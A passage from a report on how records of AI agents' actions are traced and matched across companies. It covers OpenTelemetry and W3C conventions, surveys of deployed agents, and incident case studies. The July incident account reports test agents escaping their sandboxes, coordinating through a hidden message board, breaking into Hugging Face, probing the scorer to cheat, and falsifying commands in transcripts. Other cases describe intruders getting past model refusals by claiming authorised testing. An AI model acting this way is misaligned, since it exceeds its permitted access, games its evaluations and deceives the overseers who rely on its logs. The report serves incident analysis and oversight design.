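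The missing content matters here because spans record which program called which, not where data went. The false account number arrived in the reply to the order (span `06a0`), and the agent used it in the payment (span `11a0`). Both spans are children of `01a0`, with no direct link between them. An investigator could see that the payment came after the reply, but would need the text of both to see that the number came from the supplier.

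Token counts show only the length of the missing text. In Greptime's example, a support agent's first model call has 1,523 input tokens and its second, after a database lookup, has 2,841. The input grew by 1,318 tokens, but the counts would be the same whether the addition was a genuine list of orders or a planted instruction.

The conventions let an operator who wants to keep content store it either on the span, where anyone who can read the trace can also read the content, or in separate storage with a link from the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for large or sensitive production systems, because the operator can then set different access rules and deletion dates. But if the operator keeps spans for a year and prompts for thirty days, an investigator who arrives in the second month will find links to deleted prompts. Developers may also let users shorten or filter the recorded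 messages, so a record can be missing text the investigator needs even when content recording is switched on.

Agents from different companies also export different kinds of telemetry. *Inside the LLM Call* lists traces, metrics and events for VS Code Copilot, but only log events and metrics for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code exports metrics and log events, and its support for traces is in beta.

### Conventions that are still changing

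Every version of OpenTelemetry's conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. The table draws on Greptime's account.

| Version | Main changes for agents |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Three attributes for conversation history replaced one event per message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and tool call details; a record for quality evaluations |
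| 1.39 | The MCP conventions |
| 1.40 | A span for retrieving documents; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | The tool's name became compulsory in the name of an `execute_tool` span; separate definitions for local and remote agents |

Companies adopt new versions at different times. Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that emits names from version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so until a user opts in to the latest ones, which protects existing dashboards. But the firm may record `gen_ai.provider.name` while the supplier, also following the rules, records `gen_ai.system`. If someone pooled their spans and searched for the newer name, the search would miss the supplier's model calls without producing an error.

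In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI and MCP conventions into a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that as of 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" and the repository had no official release.

The status of these conventions in December is less certain. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers to the new repository. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), published in mid-November, describes an experiment in which AI agents write the code that makes other software emit these spans. An automatic checker tests the output, and engineers review the work. By then the project's blog had announced version 1 of several other components but no release of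 these conventions, though the project may have published one without a blog post.

Greptime considers the core ideas settled and calls building on them a reasonable bet. That seems right for a company monitoring its own agents, since it can update its software and its searches together. The ideas are a weaker basis for a contract that requires four companies to keep matching records for years, so such a contract would need to name a version of the standard.

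### Restarted, dropped and sampled traces

Traces often break because a program along the way loses the context or restarts the trace, according to W3C's 2025 charter. Engineers can repair a broken trace inside one company because they control every program in it, but when a trace crosses companies, each program's owner decides how to handle it.

In a restart, the receiver starts a new trace for the request. W3C allows this for privacy, because a company that receives several requests with the same trace identifier can connect them and may guess who is behind them. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical and asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. A receiver should also restart the trace when it cannot read the header. If the supplier restarts the trace at step 6, a search of the supplier's spans for the firm's trace identifier returns no results.

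A restart does little harm if somebody records how the old trace connects to the new one. In *Controlling context propagation boundary*, an OpenTelemetry issue about calls between two organisations, pmm-sumo lists several ways to record the connection. The receiver could start its own trace and save the caller's identifier as a link, or the caller could generate a new trace identifier for the receiver to use and keep a copy. Either would let the two organisations find each other's records while keeping their traces separate. The project accepted the issue but labelled it as needing a sponsor.

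A program can also lose the context altogether. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, lists background jobs, message queues and proxies that strip headers among the common causes. Long agent tasks seem especially likely to lose it, because a supplier that needs hours to answer an order will probably put the order in a queue.

A trace can also look unbroken when a participant is missing from it, and this error is harder to notice. The W3C standard lets a program that does no tracing forward the `traceparent` unchanged. If the supplier's agent did this when it called vendor B, any span that B recorded would have the firm's span `06a0` as its parent. The supplier would not appear in the trace, and a reader could conclude that the firm had called vendor B itself.

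Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces because keeping them all costs too much. The last part of `traceparent` includes a "sampled" flag, which the caller can set to signal that it has probably recorded the request, so that the receiver can record it too. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, partly because the receiver may be under heavier load and the caller may be buggy or malicious.

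Suppose the firm, the email tool, the supplier and the payment provider each independently keep one trace in a hundred at random. The chance that all four keep the trace of this purchase is one in a hundred million. If the other three follow the firm's flag, the chance rises to one in a hundred. They could get the same result without the flag if all four applied the same rule to the trace identifier, such as keeping only traces whose identifiers have endings in the lowest hundredth of possible values. This works only if the endings are random. kalyanaj (2023), writing for the W3C working group, describes a new flag in the next version of the standard that signals to the receiver that at least the last seven bytes of the identifier are random.

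Some systems wait until a request finishes, then keep its trace if the request was slow or failed. This would not have saved the evidence in the example, because the payment to the fraudster succeeded at normal speed. A company that may need to investigate such payments should write the trace identifier into its ordinary transaction log, which it keeps in full.

### A shared identifier gives no access

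Even when nothing breaks, each organisation sees only the spans it recorded. As pmm-sumo notes, the company that receives a call does not have the first span of the trace. In the example, the supplier's monitoring system would show an order whose parent span, `06a0`, is missing. The supplier could not tell whether the firm still had that span or had never kept it.

Two records of the same call can disagree. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, gives an example in which an agent asks a tool to delete a customer's data and the request passes through a gateway. The agent's span has the status "OK", but the gateway's span records the response code 403, which means the request was refused. Someone who saw only the agent's span might believe the data had been deleted.

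To compare such accounts, one company has to ask the other for its spans. It can request everything with the trace identifier `4bf9…4736`, but the identifier does not oblige the other company to answer. The charter also mentions that tracing tools have no agreed format for exchanging trace data. Companies that both use OpenTelemetry largely avoid this problem because they already export spans in the same format.

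Some advice favors leaving traces unlinked. Langfuse, which sells monitoring for AI applications, describes separate traces as useful where different teams manage the MCP client and server. This keeps each team's data tidy for engineers, but an investigator would then have to match the two traces by time, account and content.

### Forgery, imposed costs and leaks

A `traceparent` is unsigned, so anyone can write one, and every company that handles the request can copy it. If an intruder at the email company attached the firm's trace identifier to a hundred unrelated requests, those requests would all appear to belong to the purchase. W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching identifiers to make monitoring data unusable. A matching identifier therefore suggests that two records belong to the same task, but an investigator needs other evidence, such as which account signed in, before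 relying on the match. Signed records could help.

A caller sets the sampled flag to ask the receiver to keep a record, so an outsider could also overload the receiver or run up its tracing bill by setting the flag on millions of requests. W3C suggests limiting how much a service records and treating callers who have signed in differently from those who have not. These defences are sensible, but they leave a company with the least complete records of unknown callers, including agents whose operators it may later need to find.

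Baggage carries the opposite risk, that the caller discloses too much. If the firm's software adds the employee's name or an internal project code for its own use, the same header may also reach the supplier and the payment provider. pmm-sumo warns of this risk when context passes between organisations by default, and suggests that OpenTelemetry could filter baggage on outside calls. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes a related precaution in its MCP gateway, which copies web headers into baggage only if they are on an approved list.

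`tracestate` can also leak information, such as the version of a company's monitoring software. W3C tells application owners to keep confidential information out of `tracestate` or remove the header from requests to outside systems. A cautious security team might strip all three headers from requests leaving the company's network. That would stop the leaks, but it would also remove `traceparent`, which contains only random numbers and links the records.

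### What a complete trace would leave out

Even if every company passed on the context, kept every span with its full content, and gave everything to one investigator, the trace would run only from the employee's request to the instruction to the bank. If an intruder had changed the bank details in the supplier's records two weeks earlier, that change would belong to another trace or to none. The trace also would not show the fraudster moving the money afterwards.

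Harm that builds up over many tasks is also hard to see in any one trace. In PwC's scenario of 87 unprofitable deals, each sale would normally start its own trace, and each trace would look fine. A conversation identifier would link the traces only if the deals belonged to the same conversation.

A trace also does not establish who authorised an action. A parent identifier shows that one operation called another, but not that the call was permitted. OpenTelemetry's attributes for agent spans have no field for the person who gave the agent its task, the limits that person set, or any approval given during the task. In the Kube Agentic Networking example, the agent's access token travels in a separate header from the `traceparent`. The token can help the gateway decide whether to allow the call, but it is not part of the trace context.

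The firm could add these facts as custom attributes, and the trace might include the employee's instructions if content recording were switched on. The payment provider would still have to trust the firm that this information was accurate. The tracing standards also include no check of actions against instructions. If the employee had told the agent to pay a deposit of no more than 20% and it paid 50%, every span in the trace could still have the status "OK".

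## What studies of deployed agents show

The protocols and tracing standards make many useful records optional, so which records exist depends on what companies choose to build and switch on. Researchers have mostly studied those choices from outside, by reading public documents, probing public servers and testing products.

### What public documents describe

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) collected 63 public documents about AI systems that can act, and asked what a reader could learn from each about who controls those actions. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents that describe the software around the model in some detail, so controls probably appear more often in the sample than in public writing generally.

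One coder marked each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. A demonstration of an agent's final output did not count as a trace. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry does not undo what the agent has already done.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
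| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| A way to reverse or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces are more useful for debugging than for accountability. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised that recipient or who can retract the message. Their counts support this, at least for the documents they studied. Since 37 clearly describe traces and only 17 clearly describe the limits of authority, at least 20 describe traces without being clear about authority. By the same arithmetic, at least 35 of the 37 do not clearly explain how anyone could reverse an action. A company's real logs may hold more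 than the descriptions the study covers.

Some of the gap arises because the corpus includes research prototypes and benchmarks, whose creators had no customers and little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the 17 documents that were not research papers show the same pattern. Nine clearly describe traces, one describes a check before a consequential action, and none describes a way to reverse such an action. With so few documents and a single coder, the exact numbers deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

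*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 prominent agents that people can use. Seven researchers searched public information, as it stood on 31 December 2025, to fill in 45 fields for each agent. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions, and six show a summary of the model's reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. For many of the business products, the researchers could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs, so a prospective buyer would have to ask the vendor.

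According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers did no experimental testing, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. A company with a blank field may therefore keep good logs that it has never described in public.

### Tools that change things

Missing records matter more when agents can change things as well as read them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something. Human experts agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

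Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a better guide to use than publication counts, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classifies more than half of the 8,401 projects it covers as low-value or abandoned.

Stein's study is good evidence that developers increasingly give agents the means to act, but it does not show how often those actions cross company boundaries. The action tools behind the 65% figure include any tool that changes something outside the model, even a file on the user's own computer, and software tools account for 90% of downloads. The figure also largely misses hosted tools, such as the email tool in the purchasing example, which the firm would never download because it runs on its maker's servers. Stein had download figures for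 only 3,854 of the servers, and downloads measure installations rather than use by agents.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, drove the growth in action tools. It is hard to tell from such a tool's name what an agent is doing with it, because a call to `browser_click` could open a menu or pay an invoice. These tools also let an agent use websites that have no MCP server.

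### How agents identify themselves

When an agent visits a website through a browser, the site receives no agent card or MCP request, so its operator has to work out from ordinary web traffic what kind of visitor it is. The AI Agent Index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of its 30 products. Seven products publish stable network addresses and user-agent strings, the short texts that programs send to identify themselves to websites. Six explicitly use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which lets websites verify where they came from.

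A company that publishes user-agent strings may not always use them. Perplexity publishes its strings, but the Index also cites a report by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers with generic names.

*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), a contributor article on VentureBeat, gives traffic figures for the third quarter of 2026 from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Arkose judged 77.4% of all agent sessions legitimate. In 97.7% of those legitimate sessions, the website received no verified information about the agent's identity or the person or company behind it. About three quarters of the agent sessions Arkose saw were therefore both legitimate and unverified. A website that turned away every unverified agent would lose nearly all of its legitimate ones.

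Arkose has a commercial interest in this result, because websites need its product more if agents cannot prove who they are. Stojan does not give the number of sessions or say how Arkose decided which were legitimate. Arkose can also count only the agents it recognises, so its total leaves out any that passed as people. Those agents presumably disclosed nothing, so the true share without disclosure could be higher.

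The Arkose figure is plausible because only one product in the Index signs its requests. But the Index counts each product once, while Arkose counts sessions, and a popular agent may account for millions of them. An agent without verified disclosure was also not necessarily hiding its identity, since it may have given its true name without proof.

Operators can have similar trouble with their own agents. Stojan cites a Cloud Security Alliance note reporting that 43% of organisations run agents on shared service accounts and 68% cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys with differing methods and describes itself as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, so these percentages are rough at best. In the purchasing example, if the firm's agent shared an account with other software, the payment provider could trace the order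 to the firm, but the firm might not know which program had placed it. In Arkose's February survey of 300 enterprise leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

### Seven monitoring products and one false answer

Carmel Labs' *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026) describes a test of seven products for monitoring agents. Carmel Labs built a small agent with six scenarios. In one, the agent correctly named Paris as the capital of France. The other five had planted faults: a slow reply, a false answer, a needless refusal, a server error and a Spanish reply to an English question. The false answer, that the capital is Berlin, was the most revealing.

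| Product | What it does | Result for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkly | Sends test requests from outside | Could detect it only by searching for specified text |
| Datadog Synthetic Monitoring | Sends test requests from outside | Failed a check for "Paris" but passed a check for "Berlin" |
| Logfire | Collects traces | Stored the full text and recorded a successful operation |
| Langfuse | Collects traces and can have a model judge them | The judging model marked it wrong afterwards |
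| LangSmith | Collects traces | At first stored the trace without the text |
| promptfoo | Runs tests written in advance | Failed it, along with the other four faults |
| Lakera Guard | Screens messages for attacks and sensitive content | Let it through |

The false answer is like the altered bank details in the purchasing example, because every operation succeeds and only the content is wrong. Langfuse's judging model might have detected a problem, but its result came minutes after the reply, which would be too late to stop a payment.

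The LangSmith result matters most for joining records from several companies. LangSmith initially stored 188 runs with empty inputs and outputs, because the agent used OpenTelemetry's attribute names and LangSmith looked for those of another convention, OpenInference. The text appeared once Carmel Labs made the agent send both sets of names. Langfuse also dropped every trace, without an error message, until the testers added a header to the agent's exports. Two of the three trace-collecting products therefore lost data silently at first. If the firm and the supplier chose different products, the same agent software could leave a full record at one company and an empty one at the other.

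*Soei* (2026), a proposal for observing teams of coding agents, describes the session logs of tools such as Claude Code and Cursor as vendor-specific and incomplete, with formats that change without notice. An investigator may need a different program to read each company's logs, and a format change can break any of those programs.

Carmel Labs argues for a new kind of monitoring and publishes under the brand AgentStatus, so it has an interest in finding gaps in existing products. Its comparison was also uneven. promptfoo did best partly because Carmel Labs wrote the promptfoo tests with the planted faults in mind, while Lakera Guard, which is designed to stop attacks, blocked both attacks the testers added. The company's account of Checkly is inconsistent, because it says the default check required the status code 200 and passed, although the agent should have answered with 405. The finding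 that text was missing in LangSmith is more convincing, because Carmel Labs queried the stored data directly and then fixed the problem by changing only the attribute names.

The test agent used one small model to answer one question. It used no tools and dealt with no other company. The results show how monitoring products can miss or lose information in a very simple case, but not how often this happens to real customers.

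### Nobody has counted trace context

No published study appears to measure how many MCP servers or A2A agents pass on trace context. The closest studies count servers and agents, or the protocol versions they use.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers from the official MCP registry in October and again in November. In November, 549 servers showed which generation of the protocol they supported, and 400 of those showed support for only the older one. The July rules that put the method and tool name in headers for gateways to read therefore do not yet apply to most of those 549 servers.

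The probes called no tools and sent no credentials, so they could not show what a server does with a `traceparent`. Another 275 servers required authentication and did not reveal their version. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026), a study of 179 endpoints, also found that the authentication protecting most servers limits what outsiders can inspect. This probably hides many of the servers that matter most for oversight, since a payment provider is unlikely to allow unauthenticated access.

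Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million web domains for A2A agent cards and found 310 valid ones. The count covers only public agents and excludes any that companies share privately with their partners. Cards list extensions, so someone could count how many of the 310 advertise tracing.

Probing a server from outside cannot settle the question, because the prober does not see the requests in which the server would pass on trace context to other companies. A large tool company could count how many of its incoming calls carry a `traceparent` and publish the total without exposing any customer's data. That would measure only one link in the chain, and researchers would need records from every company along a chain to measure all of it.

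### Different views of the same agents

Both the documents and the traffic data show that agents seldom prove who they are. The studies measured different things about traces. Shi and DiFranzo counted traces made for developers and researchers, and well over half of their documents clearly describe them. The Index covers features of finished products, only a third of which provide detailed traces. These findings need not conflict, since a developer can have a full trace that the customer never sees. Carmel Labs tested how much of a trace survives when it reaches a monitoring product.

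None of these studies followed a real task through every company that handled it, so nobody knows how often investigators could collect the four sets of records that the purchasing example requires, or which company's records would most often be missing. For now, the best evidence on what happens when companies compare their records comes from incidents.

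## Incidents in which each company held part of the record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. For a week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face knew what had happened on its servers but not whose agents had done it. OpenAI had records of the agents' work but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so outsiders can compare what each knew and when.

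In the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They ran in sandboxes (isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet) and without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, did some of it. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help them pass the test.

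### Which company held which records

The agents went from OpenAI to Hugging Face by way of other companies' software and services. They got out through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI used to supply agents with software packages. They then worked from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, and stored files in someone's account at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". For companies that have published no logs, the table lists what that kind of service can normally record.

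| Party | Part in the incident | Records it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the models, the agents and the test | The agents' reasoning, commands and messages to one another |
| JFrog | Wrote Artifactory | None of the agents' activity, since OpenAI ran its own copy |
| Modal's customer | Owned the application that the agents used as a base | Requests to the application and commands run on it |
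| Modal | Hosted that application | Use of its computers and network |
| Organization 1 | Hosted the account where the agents stored files | Sign-ins, uploads and downloads |
| Hugging Face | The target | Activity on its own servers and accounts |

OpenAI reported one flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on 6 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face. JFrog would not have learned from that report what the agents did afterwards.

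Early news reports confused Modal with its customer. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that Modal was at first said to be a second victim. Hugging Face then corrected its own account to say that the agents had used a customer's unsecured application and had not compromised Modal's platform. An investigator has to distinguish the platform from the customer to ask the right company for logs.

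The table is also incomplete. According to Forlini, OpenAI said in its 28 July update that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, but did not name the services. Each of those services may hold records that neither published report uses.

### From the intrusion to the match

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The agents work from the Modal customer's application and, from the 11th, inside Hugging Face's production systems |
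| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

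Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the compromise. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible and that the system looked like a tool for security research, but it could not identify the model. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without restrictions. Neither possibility covered the actual source, a developer testing its own models.

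When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, it was asking as a possible victim. OpenAI could have identified the attacker from its own logs, but nobody there yet had a reason to search them.

The alert on 19 July concerned separate actions, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI states that these actions played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion and that nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The alert came six days after the agents' last recorded action in that intrusion. The investigation that solved the case therefore began because agents had attacked OpenAI as well, and it is hard to say when OpenAI would otherwise have investigated. On 20 July, the day the companies made the match, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only that an "AI agent framework" was responsible.

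### The evidence that joined the two investigations

OpenAI's investigators traced an earlier part of the activity to the account at Organization 1. They found credentials for Hugging Face in the files they preserved from that account, and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) builds a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

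The credentials were the weakest of these clues because two intruders can steal the same password. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the incidents might be the same. The hostname pointed more directly to OpenAI, but an intruder's files can also contain a company's hostname because that company is another target. Hugging Face may have had the hostname for days without being able to tell whether OpenAI was the source or another target. The outside account was stronger evidence, because two unrelated intruders would be much less likely to use the same one in the same week. Together, the three clues left little doubt that the incidents were the same.

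The match relied on leftover files and on two security teams talking directly, without going through the police or an incident-sharing body. None of the evidence came from a system designed for matching records. Trace identifiers would probably not have helped, because an intruder has no reason to pass them on. For cases like this, Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that would let an affected party ask a vendor to search its logs.

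Account names could have led Hugging Face to the wrong people. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. A search for the owners of those accounts would have found uninvolved users whose credentials had been leaked, either by themselves or by someone else.

Two circumstances made the match easier than usual. Hugging Face had gone public on 16 July, so OpenAI's staff knew there was an incident to compare with their own. OpenAI was also both the operator and the model vendor, so it had the agents' full transcripts and controlled the servers they ran on. If the agents had belonged to one of OpenAI's customers, OpenAI would have held the model calls, but the customer would have had to find the alert and the files from Organization 1. A week is therefore probably a short time for such a match, even though it was long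 enough for the agents to finish.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which gives about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The account of these actions comes from logs that the agents left on the Modal customer's application. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while working to stop the intrusion. Its staff matched the entries to commands and test submissions, then checked them against the company's own logs from its data-processing servers and API. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, and the staff deciphered most of these with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

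The daily figures give an idea of how much Hugging Face would have missed without the outside logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server early on the 11th. The 4,914 actions on the previous two days were 28% of the total. Hugging Face's production logs could have shown little of this preparation, since most of it took place on other companies' systems.

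OpenAI had its own records of those two days, but Hugging Face did not yet know to ask OpenAI for them. The application belonged to a third party and had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's cluster. If its owner had shut it down, or the agents had wiped it, before Hugging Face got the logs, the first public account of the intrusion would have left out how it began.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, because a file full of attack commands looks much the same whether an intruder or an investigator sends it. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the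 attack, and if it had used OpenAI's commercial service, it would have sent its evidence to the company responsible.

### What only the agents' transcripts could show

In its timeline, Hugging Face calls the intruder "the agent", but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. They were among about 1,200 that had discovered how to leave each other messages through Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own systems but not the messages they used to coordinate.

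The accounts also differ on why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI has the same transcripts, yet its report describes agents looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues give more detailed evidence for their reading, but the hundreds of agents may have had more than one motive.

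OpenAI's records also contain a pattern that no other company could have found and that helps explain how the trouble started. In OpenAI's internal runs, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. After their second visit they found that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader set for the third. That set still lacked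 a small fraction of the activity. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Some of the transcripts were also wrong. The agents had looked for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had in places made it appear that they ran a different command from the real one. All the cases the researchers saw were small. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the record. Either way, a log from the server that received the command would be a useful check, and for the Hugging Face intrusion that log belonged to another company.

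### Warning signs inside OpenAI

The boundary between companies explains only part of the delay. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem for weeks, and different people had seen different parts of it.

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported agents scanning the research network. The responders traced this to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

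Agent traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that a person or program had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet responders had identified it only eight days before the outage investigation began. OpenAI could have connected those two findings without a contract, a shared identifier or another company's permission. It accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats them as warnings that the company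 missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI has since expanded the automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It estimates that the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because many agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and did not include how many false alarms the team would have had to sort through that week.

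An earlier event also involved both companies. On 26 May, agents used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository and small applications on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. OpenAI's systems logged the requests, while Hugging Face would have seen users signing in with valid credentials. There is no sign that the companies compared these records at the time. Inquiries into liability may reveal more of OpenAI's internal record, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

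### One intruder and two model vendors in Mexico

An intruder who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 used models from two companies, whereas one company ran both models in the July case. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the intruder worked interactively with Anthropic's Claude Code, sent the stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis, and then used the output to give Claude new tasks.

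Anthropic could therefore record the requests to Claude and the commands that Claude wrote. Text from GPT-4.1 would have reached Anthropic as part of the intruder's prompts, with nothing reliable to show its source. OpenAI could record the stolen data and the resulting reports, but not how the intruder used them. Each agency could log the commands that reached its own servers. None of these parties had a direct record of the whole cycle, in which Claude helped steal data and GPT-4.1 helped choose the next target.

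Researchers recovered a record of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands, spread over 34 sessions, from the intruder's own servers. Each prompt led to about five commands on average. An agency that reconstructed every command on its servers would still have lacked the prompts that explained them.

The recovered files have not settled how many people ran the campaign. Check Point Research describes a single operator, whereas Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the campaign to a small group. Both accounts draw on the same investigation by the security company Gambit. Session logs are weak evidence on this point because several people can type into one account.

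Gambit first published its findings on 24 February, after the campaign had ended. According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. A vendor can close accounts only on its own service, so an intruder who uses two vendors can carry on with the second unless that vendor also finds out.

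### A server with Claude and Codex sessions

A smaller case from June 2026 shows in more detail what an agent leaves on the computer where it runs. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* examines files from a server that an intruder had taken over. The intruder had put both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server and was using them to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine and gave the copy to OALABS's security researchers.

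Both agents save their sessions on the machine where they run. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents had used, the models' reasoning and the requests that the vendors' safeguards had blocked. The same directory held programs the agents had written and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies. Anthropic would have had only the Claude calls, and OpenAI only the much smaller number of Codex calls. Each breached company would have had its own logs and perhaps no sign that the others had been breached.

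Blocked requests would have given the vendors little evidence of the intrusion. Claude blocked nine requests and Codex blocked one, which is less than one for every hundred sessions. The intruder usually told the models that the work was authorised security testing, as thousands of real testers do. The contents of the directory showed much more clearly that the work was not authorised.

The account behind the Claude sessions could have been misleading too. OALABS found that the intruder had copied a working Claude installation from a software developer's server, which somebody had compromised on 2 February. The session logs show the developer and the intruder using the same installation. If the copy still carried the developer's login, Anthropic's records would have linked the attacks to the developer's account, and an investigator who relied on that link would have accused the developer,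 who was one of the victims.

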